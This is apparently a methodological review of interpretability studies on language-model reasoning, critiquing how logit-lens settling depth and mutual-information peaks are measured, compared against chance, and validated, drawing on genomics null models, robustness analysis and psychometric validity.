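| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
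| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Selecting by the ratio matched or beat the full vote every time and beat self-certainty seven times out of eight. This is better evidence than the binned correlations because it compares answers to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't produce the gain. But the gains are small. An AIME year has 30 problems, so two percentage points are less than one problem. The paper also reports two scores for the full vote on AIME 2025, 92.7 here and 90.0 elsewhere.

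The accuracy achieved with only 50 tokens is also evidence against interpreting the ratio as a measure of effort. On AIME 2025, ratios computed from the first 50 tokens gave 94.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for the first 2,000 tokens and 94.0 percent for the whole answer. In the first 50 tokens, the model has usually only begun to restate the problem. The correct answer in the example above begins by proposing to parse the geometry and define coordinates. If ratios from such openings predict success as well as ratios from full solutions, the ratio may reflect a style of answer that tends to be correct rather than hard thinking at the difficult steps.

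### Can the output matrix read the middle layers?

In *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's intermediate distributions gradually approached the final one, often getting close well before the last layer. The post also explains that the method could fail if a model rotated its hidden states into a different coordinate system at every layer. The model could still perform the same computation without losing information, but the output matrix would turn the intermediate states into nonsense. The post suggests that transformers mostly avoid this because each layer adds to the existing hidden state, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates.

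Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the format of hidden states drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the last one. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the latest input token rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words over others. Averaged over many texts, its distributions differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final distributions of a small and a large Pythia model.

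Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each hidden state before applying the output matrix:

tuned lens at a layer = logit lens(A × hidden state + b)

For each layer, researchers train a separate matrix A and vector b so that the tuned lens's prediction matches the model's final distribution. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. In one GPT-Neo example, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at earlier layers. A token that appears to settle at layer 21 under the logit lens may therefore have settled earlier, in a format the output matrix can't decode.

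The tuned lens may not give the true settling depth either, because it is trained to predict the final output and so may predict results that later layers have yet to compute. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They wanted to measure how close a hidden state is to one from which the model can read out the answer directly, not what the state would become after further processing. Both quantities are reasonable to measure, but they can give different depths for the same token. Chen and colleagues mention the tuned lens but don't recalculate their ratio with it.

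A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the last layer, averaged over many texts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which such a change passes through the remaining layers unaltered. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* compared the two lenses on GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models Chen and colleagues used, as it navigated grid mazes. The more probability the Jacobian lens gave to direction words at a token, the better a trained probe could predict the next move from that token's hidden state. The logit lens ranked tokens poorly by this measure, except for the tenth it scored highest. A weak logit-lens reading in this model is therefore poor evidence that the hidden state doesn't yet contain the information.

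If the lens's error were the same for every token, it would raise all the ratios and couldn't explain why correct answers have higher ratios. An error that varies by type of token is a more serious problem, because correct and incorrect answers may contain those types in different proportions.

### Word type, difficulty and uncertainty

Settling depth varies with the type of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four language models and found that punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" reach the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. This is partly because early layers favour common words whatever the context. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer but about a third of the final ones. An early layer can therefore match a final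 prediction of "the" without using the context.

Chen and colleagues show a similar pattern in one GPT-OSS-120B response, where "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after "+" and "=" and the final answer settled late. A response made up mostly of calculations would therefore have a higher ratio than a rambling one, even if the model processed each type of token the same way in both. A researcher could test this by predicting each response's ratio from its words alone, using each word's average settling depth, and checking whether the difference between the actual and predicted ratios still predicts accuracy.

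Word type and effort partly overlap as explanations, since the result of a sum is harder to predict than "and". Belrose and colleagues found that examples that take more training steps to learn also tend to be classified in later layers. Curth and colleagues tested difficulty more directly with short stories about families, in which a model had to combine a chain of 2 to 10 relationships to name another, such as "grandson", always in a single token. In several of the larger models, logit-lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, but most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also review two 2025 studies, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, that found no link between difficulty and the use of depth, though both averaged over all the tokens in an answer.

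Late settling can also occur on an easy task. In an example from *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 reads a passage that is about to repeat the phrase "when people say plasma". The model only has to copy "plasma", but the word doesn't rank first in the logit lens until the very last layers.

Another possible cause is that the last layers adjust the model's confidence. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models, the logit-lens distribution became more concentrated in the later layers and then spread out again near the end. They suggest that this may improve calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. This spreading can keep the divergence above 0.5 until a late layer without changing the top choice, but it is less likely to explain the correlation with accuracy. If late-settling tokens were mainly uncertain ones, answers with many of them should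 be less confident, and Chen and colleagues found that less confident answers were usually less accurate.

### Two definitions of settling

Chen and colleagues describe settling depth as the point where the distribution stops changing, but their formula only requires it to come close to the final distribution once. The formula tracks the lowest divergence so far and counts the token as settled at the first layer where this minimum reaches 0.5, even if the divergence later rises. Yauw and colleagues, who reused the probe alongside mutual-information peaks, define settling as the first layer from which the divergence stays below 0.5.

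The two rules can disagree about the same token. Suppose a ten-layer model gives these divergences:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Running minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The token settles at layer 3 under Chen and colleagues' original rule, but at layer 9 under Yauw and colleagues' later rule, because the divergence goes back above 0.5 at layer 4 and stays there through layer 8. With a depth fraction of 0.85, the deep layers of this model start at layer 9, so the token is deep only under the later rule.

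Yauw and colleagues' rule better fits the idea of a prediction that stops changing. It would also classify a common word as late if an early layer matched it by default and later layers moved away from it and then back. Apart from exact ties at the threshold, their rule never gives a smaller depth than Chen and colleagues' rule for the same divergences, so it can only add deep tokens. This may be one reason why 46 to 76 percent of tokens are deep in Yauw and colleagues' study, compared with 14 and 19 percent in the two answers Chen and colleagues print.

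The studies also used different models and may have applied the logit lens differently. Yauw and colleagues rescale each hidden state with the model's final normalisation step before applying the output matrix, as Belrose and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues' published formula omits this step, though their code may include it. Without it, smaller hidden states would produce flatter distributions, so the size of a hidden state would affect when its token appears to settle.

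The studies also differ in which types of word settle late. Yauw and colleagues found that spaces, punctuation and words such as "the" dominate their deep tokens, but such tokens often settled early in Chen and colleagues' example and in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. Some of the conflict may arise because common words top any list of raw counts. The change of rule may explain more of it, but Gupta and colleagues also compared the first and last layers at which a word crossed a given rank and found similar patterns for both. Yauw and colleagues don't compare the two rules on the same traces or test whether their version of the ratio predicts accuracy, so Chen and colleagues' correlations are not evidence about the tokens that Yauw and colleagues call deep.

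## What does it show when the two probes pick the same tokens?

The overlap shows less than it seems to, because the depth probe selects so many tokens that even randomly placed peaks would often land on one. Yauw and colleagues ran both probes on the same reasoning traces and found that 63 to 94 percent of mutual-information peaks were also deep-thinking tokens, the ones the depth probe selects, but these made up 46 to 76 percent of all tokens. The two probes probably agree more often than chance in most of the settings tested. The published results don't show how much more often, or whether the agreement has anything to do with reasoning.

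### Independence or containment?

Yauw and colleagues combined the probes because each leaves out something the other measures. The mutual-information probe reads only the last layer, so it doesn't measure the processing in earlier layers. The depth probe follows tokens through the layers but flags too many to single out the important ones. The researchers hoped that using both would identify a small set of tokens that are relevant to the answer and take a lot of computation.

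They set out two hypotheses. Under "independence", peaks fall on deep and shallow tokens alike, and relevance has little to do with depth. Under "containment", every peak is a deep-thinking token. To decide between them, they calculated

inclusion ratio = peaks that are also deep-thinking tokens / all peaks

A ratio close to 1 would support containment. The paper doesn't state what ratio to expect if peaks and depth are unrelated, but by definition it is the share of all tokens that are deep, or the base rate. The expected ratio is about 0.10 when the base rate is 10 percent and 0.76 when it is 76 percent.

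The more tokens the depth probe flags as deep, the easier it is to get containment by chance. If every token were deep, containment would be perfect wherever the peaks fell. This contradicts Yauw and colleagues' argument that containment would be a non-trivial result because the depth probe flags so many tokens.

The researchers tested Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, three of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model solved 200 problems in each of four domains: school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP), true-or-false logic expressions, and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). For each combination of model and domain, they pooled the peaks from all 200 traces and counted how many were deep. Qwen-7B had too few peaks on logic and commonsense problems to give a result. Across the other ten combinations, an average of 82 percent of peaks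 were deep, which the researchers call "decisive evidence" for containment over independence.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which 600 are deep-thinking tokens and 20 are peaks. If the peaks fell at random, the expected number on deep tokens would be

20 × 600 / 1,000 = 12

Now suppose that 17 of the 20 peaks are deep. That is 85 percent, about the median in the study. The lift compares this with chance:

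lift = observed overlap / overlap expected by chance = 17 / 12 ≈ 1.4

A lift of 1 would mean that peaks are no more likely to be deep than other tokens. A lift of 1.4 is a real difference, since random placement would put 17 or more of the 20 peaks on deep tokens only about 1.5 percent of the time. The highest possible lift in this trace is 1.67, which would require all 20 peaks to be deep. But random placement would put 12 peaks on deep tokens on average, so the evidence for a connection comes from the five additional matches.

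Yauw and colleagues also found that between 1 and 10 percent of deep-thinking tokens are peaks. They call the contrast between this low share and the high inclusion ratio "the key finding", and take it as a sign that peaks act as a filter on deep tokens. Random peaks would produce the same contrast, because there are far fewer peaks than deep tokens. In the example, random peaks would give an inclusion ratio of 60 percent, and only 2 percent of deep tokens would be peaks. The observed figures are 85 percent and 2.8 percent.

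### Base rates for each model and domain

The range of 46 to 76 percent covers all three models. Yauw and colleagues give one narrower range, 47 to 67 percent, when they discuss Llama-8B's logic and commonsense results. They compare the overlap with chance only in that sentence. They don't list a base rate for each combination, so the table shows the lowest and highest lift that these ranges allow.

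| Model and domain | Peaks that are deep | Possible base rate | Possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, mathematics | 77% | 46–76% | 1.01–1.67 |
| Qwen-7B, code | 91% | 46–76% | 1.20–1.98 |
| Qwen-14B, mathematics | 84% | 46–76% | 1.11–1.83 |
| Qwen-14B, code | 87% | 46–76% | 1.14–1.89 |
| Qwen-14B, logic | 94% | 46–76% | 1.24–2.04 |
| Qwen-14B, commonsense | 91% | 46–76% | 1.20–1.98 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 85% | 46–76% | 1.12–1.85 |
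| Llama-8B, code | 63% | 46–76% | 0.83–1.37 |
| Llama-8B, logic | 72% | 47–67% | 1.07–1.53 |
| Llama-8B, commonsense | 78% | 47–67% | 1.16–1.66 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the overlap is higher than the highest possible base rate, so the two probes' picks are probably not strictly independent there. The exception is Llama-8B on code, where the overlap of 63 percent is within the range of possible base rates, so peaks could be deep less often than other tokens. Yauw and colleagues describe Llama-8B's logic and commonsense results as well above chance, but if the base rate for logic is 67 percent, the logic result is only five percentage points above chance.

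In principle, the missing base rates could be worked out from other results:

base rate = inclusion ratio × share of tokens that are peaks / share of deep tokens that are peaks

In practice, the last quantity is mostly rounded to figures such as 0.01 or 0.02, which is too coarse. For Qwen-7B on code, the numbers are also inconsistent. An average of 15.3 peaks per trace, 91 percent of them deep, gives about 14 shared tokens. If those are 2 percent of the deep tokens, a typical trace must have about 700 deep tokens, or at least 550 allowing for rounding. But the researchers stopped this model at 512 tokens. The mismatch may arise because the peak count comes from their separate test of different bandwidths, which found peaks in 94 percent of the code problems, compared with 79.5 percent in the main results.

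A stricter definition of depth would make the test more demanding. Chen and colleagues report two ratios, the higher of which is 19 percent. If that were the base rate and 82 percent of peaks were deep, the lift would be more than 4.

### What the significance tests compare

Yauw and colleagues report many significance tests on the overlap, some with extremely small p-values, but none compares the overlap with the base rate. For each domain, they test whether the inclusion ratio is the same in all the models, and then compare the models in pairs.

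The paper puts most emphasis on a comparison that found no difference between the models. On mathematics, 84.4 percent of Qwen-14B's peaks and 84.5 percent of Llama-8B's were deep (p = 0.95). The paper takes this as evidence that containment carries over from one architecture to another. But the ratios would also match if the two models had the same share of deep tokens and peaks were unrelated to depth. The differences found between models are just as hard to interpret, since a model can have a higher inclusion ratio simply because more of its tokens are deep.

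The result of a test against chance would depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all tokens that are deep. Qwen-7B had roughly 850 peaks on mathematics, of which 77.3 percent were deep. That would be about 18 standard errors above chance if 46 percent of all tokens were deep, but only 0.9 standard errors above chance, which is not significant, if 76 percent were. These calculations treat each peak as an independent observation, but peaks from the same trace are likely to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

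### Is depth "necessary" for relevance?

Yauw and colleagues' data support the claim that peaks tend to be deep. They conclude something stronger, that being deep is "necessary but not sufficient" for a token to be relevant to the reasoning, and that a deep token is relevant if it is also a peak. But by their own measure of relevance, depth isn't necessary, because between 6 and 37 percent of relevant tokens are shallow.

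The claim that being a peak is sufficient for relevance is circular, because this study identifies relevant tokens by their peaks. Testing the claim would require identifying relevant tokens some other way and then checking whether the peaks are among them. The best independent evidence is still the experiment in which Qian and colleagues banned common peak words and accuracy fell. That experiment selected tokens by word and did not measure depth, so it can't show that deep peaks matter more than shallow ones.

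### Other explanations for the overlap

Even a lift well above 1 would not explain why the two probes agree. They may agree because both depend on the last layer. If the final layers change a token's hidden state unusually strongly, the token's prediction may settle late, and its last-layer state may also be unusual enough to make it an outlier in the mutual-information scores. The probes would then agree on that token whether or not it was related to the correct answer.

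The opening word of the trace could also inflate the overlap, because it is often a peak. For Qwen-7B on mathematics, it would make up 6 to 14 percent of all peaks. If that model's usual opening word, "First", tends to settle late at the start of a trace, the pooled count includes the same fact dozens of times.

Word type is probably the most important alternative explanation, because it affects both probes. Gupta and colleagues found that at layer 10 of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction already matched the final one almost twice as often for punctuation and words such as "the" as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A token's position in a phrase also matters. When the same model recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first, second and third tokens reached the top rank at around layers 27, 20 and 12 respectively. Many typical peak words, such as "So", "Let" and "First", begin a sentence,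 and their predictions may settle late for a similar reason, since the model has to choose a direction for the sentence before continuing it.

A difference between word types could account for the whole lift in the earlier example. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 tokens are punctuation and spaces, and 90 percent of these are deep. The other 600 are words and numbers, and 40 percent of these are deep. The total is still 600 deep tokens. If 18 of the 20 peaks fall on punctuation or spaces, the overlap expected by chance is

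18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 17

This equals the observed overlap, so the lift falls from 1.4 to 1.0 once the calculation takes word type into account.

Some of the study's results fit this explanation. Qwen-7B's peaks on code are mostly punctuation, and 91 percent of them are deep. Llama-8B's peaks on code are mostly words such as "Wait", "So" and "Okay", and only 63 percent are deep. Yauw and colleagues suggest that reasoning words may settle in the middle layers more often than code symbols do. If they are right, the overlap in code is weakest for the words that Qian and colleagues called thinking tokens. Yauw and colleagues also suggest another explanation. The bandwidth rule they used for Llama-8B finds peaks in many more problems and may include less important tokens. Qwen-14B doesn't fit the pattern, because its peaks on mathematics are mostly words such as "So" and "Let", and 84 percent are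 deep.

### Why do the two lists of words differ?

Yauw and colleagues report that the two sets of tokens have "disjoint" vocabularies. The most common peaks are reasoning words such as "So" and "Wait" and structural words such as "First" and "Total", while the most common deep-thinking tokens are spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". This is compatible with the finding that most peaks are deep, because there are far fewer peaks than deep tokens. If all 20 peaks in a trace were the word "So" and all were deep, "So" would still be only 20 of the 600 deep tokens, and commas would be far more common.

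However, "disjoint" is too strong, because the researchers cite as evidence that fewer than half of the 20 most common words appear on both lists, which allows up to nine shared words. Their description of the peaks also fits Qwen-7B poorly. At the bandwidth used for the main results, that model's most common peaks are whitespace and digits on mathematics, and punctuation on code.

The difference between the lists shows that peaks aren't a random sample of deep tokens, since a random sample would contain mostly the same common words. So the mutual-information probe must select tokens by something other than depth. That could be relevance to the answer, as Yauw and colleagues believe, or word type. Raw counts aren't enough to tell which, and they don't show how depth varies by word. A more useful table would list the percentage of each word's occurrences that are peaks and the percentage that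 are deep.

### Tests with matched random peaks

Geneticists face a similar problem when they test whether two kinds of feature overlap along a chromosome more than chance would produce. They often compare the real overlap with the overlap in many randomised versions of the data. *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2014) shows that the result depends on how much of the original structure the randomised versions keep. Keeping more structure usually gives larger p-values, so a randomisation that keeps too little of it can produce false positives.

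One of their concerns is that neighbouring positions tend to be alike. *The Genomic HyperBrowser* (2011), which describes software for such comparisons, gives the example of a chemical mark on chromosomes that overlaps with a family of repeated DNA sequences. The p-values were lower when the randomisation ignored the dependence between neighbours. Reasoning traces may have the same problem, because a passage of calculation could contain many peaks and many deep tokens close together.

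A researcher could keep the deep tokens in place and move only the peaks. Stricter limits on how the peaks move rule out more explanations for the overlap.

| How to move the peaks | What stays the same | Explanation ruled out if the real overlap is still higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere within the same trace | Number of peaks and deep tokens in each trace | Some problems have more of both |
| All together, by the same random distance, wrapping round at the end | Also the spacing between peaks | Peaks and deep tokens both occur in clusters |
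| To a token of the same type in the same part of the trace | Word type and approximate position | Both probes favour certain types or positions |
| To another occurrence of the same word in the trace | The exact word | Both probes favour certain words |

The first test already improves on comparing the pooled overlap with an overall base rate. Suppose two traces have equal length, one with 90 percent deep tokens and 18 peaks, the other with 30 percent deep tokens and 2 peaks. The overall base rate is 60 percent, so the expected number of shared tokens is 12. But placing the peaks at random within each trace would give 16.8 on average, so the pooled comparison would show a lift of 1.4 even if peaks and depth were unrelated in both traces.

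For any of these tests, the procedure is the same:

1. Remove the opening token of every trace, and count the peaks that are deep in the real data.
2. Move the peaks at random according to the chosen rule, and count again.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times.
4. Calculate a p-value from the number of random counts at least as high as the real one, as in the test against networks with random weights.

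These tests need only the positions of the peaks and deep tokens, so nobody would have to run the models again. The strictest rule isn't necessarily the best because, as Ferkingstad and colleagues point out, preserving every feature of the data leaves only the original data, with nothing to compare it to. Many words also occur only once in a trace, so they can't be matched with another occurrence there. And if "So" settles late because the model does more computation there, matching by word would remove part of the effect that Yauw and colleagues are looking for. The comparison would still show whether "So" settles later at a peak than elsewhere. If it doesn't, the peaks provide no information about depth beyond what a list of words could provide.

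Moving the peaks can't rule out an effect of the shared last layer. Researchers could test for that effect by recalculating the peaks from a layer below the deep range, such as layer 20 of Qwen-7B, and checking whether they still fall on deep tokens. They could also score traces against the answers to other problems, a control that neither mutual-information study included. If the peaks from these mismatched answers fell on deep tokens just as often, the overlap would not be evidence that the model does extra computation at answer-relevant tokens.

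### Using one probe to filter the other

Yauw and colleagues' main argument for combining the probes doesn't depend on their conclusion about containment. The probes measure different things, and a researcher can reasonably use one to narrow down the other's results without treating their agreement as confirmation. Someone with 600 deep-thinking tokens to examine might well start with the 17 that are also peaks, because that list is short enough to read.

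But a short list isn't necessarily a good one. Choosing 20 tokens at random would cut the 600 deep tokens to about 12. And the larger the share of peaks that are deep, the less the depth probe contributes to the selection. If every peak were deep, it would remove none of them. In the example, it removes three of 20.

To show that the filter works, researchers would have to compare deep peaks with shallow peaks and with deep tokens that aren't peaks, ideally with the same words in all three groups. If combining the probes is worthwhile, the chance of a right answer, measured by sampling continuations, should change more at tokens that both probes select than at tokens that only one selects.

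## When does a second measurement confirm the first?

A second measurement confirms a claim based on the first if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Agreement between two probes is therefore weak evidence when the same mistake can affect both. This problem is common because researchers usually run both probes on the same model and texts.

### How much a second result adds

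The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim about a model starts with a 20 percent probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If a probe gives a positive result for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives even odds, or a probability of 50 percent.

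The value of a second positive result depends on how likely it was once the first had come out positive:

added ratio = P(second positive | first positive, claim true) / P(second positive | first positive, claim false)

If the second probe is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, it contributes another factor of 4. If it only repeats the first probe's result, it will be positive whether or not the claim is true, so it contributes a factor of 1. If it repeats the first result half the time and is otherwise independent, it will be positive 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 60 percent when it is false.

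| Second probe | Ratio it adds | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Copies the first half the time | 1.5 | 6 | 60% |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 4 | 50% |

If a second probe repeats even some of the first probe's errors, most of the benefit of using it is lost. The two probes' errors should therefore be independent. Their scores should still agree, just as two good thermometers rise and fall together because both follow the temperature. A high correlation between the scores therefore doesn't show whether the errors are independent. To find out, a researcher needs to check how often both probes support the claim in cases where it is known to be false.

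### How probes come to share errors

Two probes can look quite different and still have a source of error in common.

| What the probes share | How both can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | An unusual last-layer state makes a token look both informative and slow to settle |
| Labels | Both learn the same labelling mistakes, or the same accidental correlation |
| Prompts | Both respond to a type of word that is common in those texts |
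| Choice of layer | The researcher picks the layer where the two probes happen to agree best |
| Training target | Both learn to predict the same imperfect stand-in for the property |

Judges can also share errors with the models they rate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings of their behaviour. It uses human ratings as the main standard because language-model judges might share biases with those models.

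Philosophers of science have studied this problem under the name of robustness analysis, or checking a result by several methods. William Wimsatt, who helped to develop the idea, warned that robustness can be an illusion. One of his examples was a set of mathematical models in biology, in all of which natural selection between groups was weak. The models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

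Jonah Schupbach argues that a second method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the first result. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jittering in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Checking pollen from a hundred more plants would not have tested this, but Brown ruled it out by finding that particles of powdered rock jittered too. Similarly, repeating a logit lens measurement of settling depth with the tuned lens could rule out some decoding errors as the explanation, but not the possibility that settling depth mainly reflects word type.

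Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found an exception to the rule that varied evidence is better. Suppose an instrument has a 10 percent chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise gives positive results at random 20 percent of the time. Two positive results from separate instruments have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Two from the same instrument have a ratio of about 3.8, because a random instrument would rarely be positive twice, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works. But this argument works only if a bad instrument makes new random errors each time. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same hidden states, so repeating the measurement adds no evidence.

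Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply robustness analysis to methods for explaining AI models. They require different methods to agree about the same model, and to give different explanations for different models. Several kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier, fail the second requirement because they look much the same for a trained network and a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar failures, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and two families of causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. These methods could therefore agree about a trained network and all be wrong.

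This kind of control estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If two probes agree on a finding in 85 percent of trained networks and 80 percent of random ones, the ratio is 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, so their agreement is only weak evidence that training produced the finding.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. They therefore called a test a "trait-method unit". To separate the two influences, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements:

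1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. A test lacks discriminant validity if its results agree too closely with the results of tests that measure something else.

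The method of measurement can strongly influence the results. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, but 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty. The honesty ratings predicted the courtesy test (0.14) slightly better than the honesty test (0.12). The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than either trait.

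By this standard, the overlap between mutual-information peaks and deep-thinking tokens is not convergent evidence. Yauw and colleagues treat relevance to the answer and depth of computation as different properties and measure each by only one method. High overlap could mean that the properties are related or that the methods are related. A better design could also measure relevance by how much the chance of a right answer changes at a token, and depth by whether the prediction changes when the model skips its last layers. The two relevance measures should then agree with each other better than either agrees with the depth measures.

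Recent work on AI models has adopted parts of this approach. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether benchmarks meant to test the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to test different ones. *Don't Ask* (2026) makes a similar comparison with probes for states such as wellbeing and interest. A probe's score at a single token that opens a response had a median correlation of 0.37 with the same probe's score over the response, compared with 0.14 in absolute value with other probes' scores. The probes distinguish the states to some degree. But both scores come from the same probe, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability (agreement between very similar methods) than to validity (agreement between very different ones).

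Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies the discriminant test to trained probes and shows why accuracy can't replace it. Suppose T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and N does the same for the food. Consider two probes:

score 1 = T

score 2 = T + 0.5 × N

The second probe scores good-service reviews 1 or 1.5 and bad-service reviews 0 or 0.5. Both probes therefore rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, so both have an AUROC of 1. Yet changing only the comments about food shifts the second probe's score by 0.5, half as much as changing the comments about service.

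Klein found the same problem in real probes, using reviews that people had rewritten to change only one aspect. When food and service quality matched in 90 percent of the training reviews, nine probes on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. Rewriting the food comments shifted these probes' service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the average score gap between good and bad service. When food and service quality were uncorrelated in training, the shift for the most accurate probes was 2 to 28 percent.

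Two probes trained on the correlated reviews would probably agree on most new reviews, and would tend to make the same mistake when a review praised the service and criticised the food, so their agreement would be weak evidence of which aspect they measure. Klein suggests choosing probes by their accuracy on those conflicting reviews. On the same model, this lowered the average shift from 69 to 54 percent, or to 34 percent when the candidates included probes with the food direction removed. Accuracy fell only slightly.

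### A check that contains its own answer

Yauw and colleagues built the answer into their comparison of "Genuine" and "Lucky" problems, because they used mutual-information peaks both to define the two groups and to tell them apart. The definitions depend on how stable a problem's peaks are across its three traces:

stability = number of peaks found in all three traces / number of peaks found in any trace

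A problem is Genuine if the model solved it every time and its stability is above zero, Lucky if the model solved it at least once and its stability is zero, and Silent if the model never solved it. A solved problem with no peaks is therefore Lucky by definition, although the researchers described these groups as independent of the peak statistics.

| Model | Genuine | Lucky, no peaks | Lucky, no recurring peaks | Solved all three times |
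|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 58 | 58 | 43 | 159 |
| Qwen-14B | 68 | 99 | 21 | 188 |
| Llama-8B | 68 | 1 | 47 | 116 |

In every row, the first three numbers add up to the last. This strongly suggests that the researchers counted a problem as Lucky only if the model solved it all three times, and put every other problem in the Silent group. If so, the Genuine and Lucky groups differ only in their peaks, not in correctness.

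The direction of the result also appears to be reversed. The researchers report the rank-biserial correlation, an effect size that compares every Genuine problem with every Lucky one. Its size is the difference between the share of pairs in which the Genuine problem has more peaks and the share in which the Lucky one does. For peak counts, it is −0.83 for Qwen-7B, −0.93 for Qwen-14B and −0.66 for Llama-8B. In the main text, the researchers interpret the minus sign to mean that Genuine problems have fewer peaks, and suggest that real solutions need only a few anchor points.

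The paper's appendix implies the opposite. It gives an effect size of −1.0 for Genuine problems against Lucky problems with no peaks. Genuine problems must have more peaks in every one of those pairs, so a minus sign has to mean more. The combined figures follow the same convention. For Qwen-14B, the effect size for Lucky problems with non-recurring peaks is −0.575, and the weighted average is

(99 × −1.0 + 21 × −0.575) / 120 = −0.926

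This matches the reported value. Almost 90 percent of that value comes from the 99 problems without peaks, and that part would be the same whatever the peaks measure.

The appendix presents the comparison with non-recurring peaks as the meaningful one, with effect sizes between −0.58 and −0.66. That comparison is partly circular too, because a problem with more peaks has more chances for one to recur. If each peak had a 10 percent chance of recurring in the other two traces, a problem with ten peaks would have a 65 percent chance of being classified as Genuine, compared with 10 percent for a problem with one peak.

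Yauw and colleagues avoided this circularity when they compared stability with correctness alone. Among problems with peaks, those the model solved all three times did not differ significantly in stability from the rest (p = 0.31 for Qwen-7B, 0.20 for Qwen-14B and 0.07 for Llama-8B). The test statistics imply that if each solved problem is paired with each of the rest, the solved one had the more stable peaks in 56, 67 and 57 percent of pairs respectively, counting ties as half. The Qwen-14B result is nearly uninformative because only five of its problems with peaks were outside the solved group. The Llama-8B comparison, with 115 problems against 81, does not rule out a weak relationship.

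### Do the same peaks recur?

Average stability was low, between 0.09 and 0.28 depending on the model, but these figures don't measure the reliability of the probe alone. A new seed produces a different text, so a peak can disappear because the model generated other words. Running the probe again on the same trace would return the same peaks.

The recurring peaks are also less interesting than the averages suggest. Suppose the peaks are "First", "So" and "12" in one trace, "First" and "Wait" in another, and "First" and "So" in a third. Only one of the four distinct peaks appears in all three traces, so the stability is 1/4, or 0.25, and that peak is the word that opens each trace.

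This seems to be common in the real data. For Qwen-14B, the opening word "Okay" was a peak in all three traces 55 times. A recurring "Okay" is enough to make a solved problem Genuine, and only five problems with peaks lie outside the solved group. If each problem counts once, at least 50 of the 68 Genuine problems therefore have a recurring "Okay", so for this model the label may often reflect little more than how the trace began.

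### Training a model against a probe

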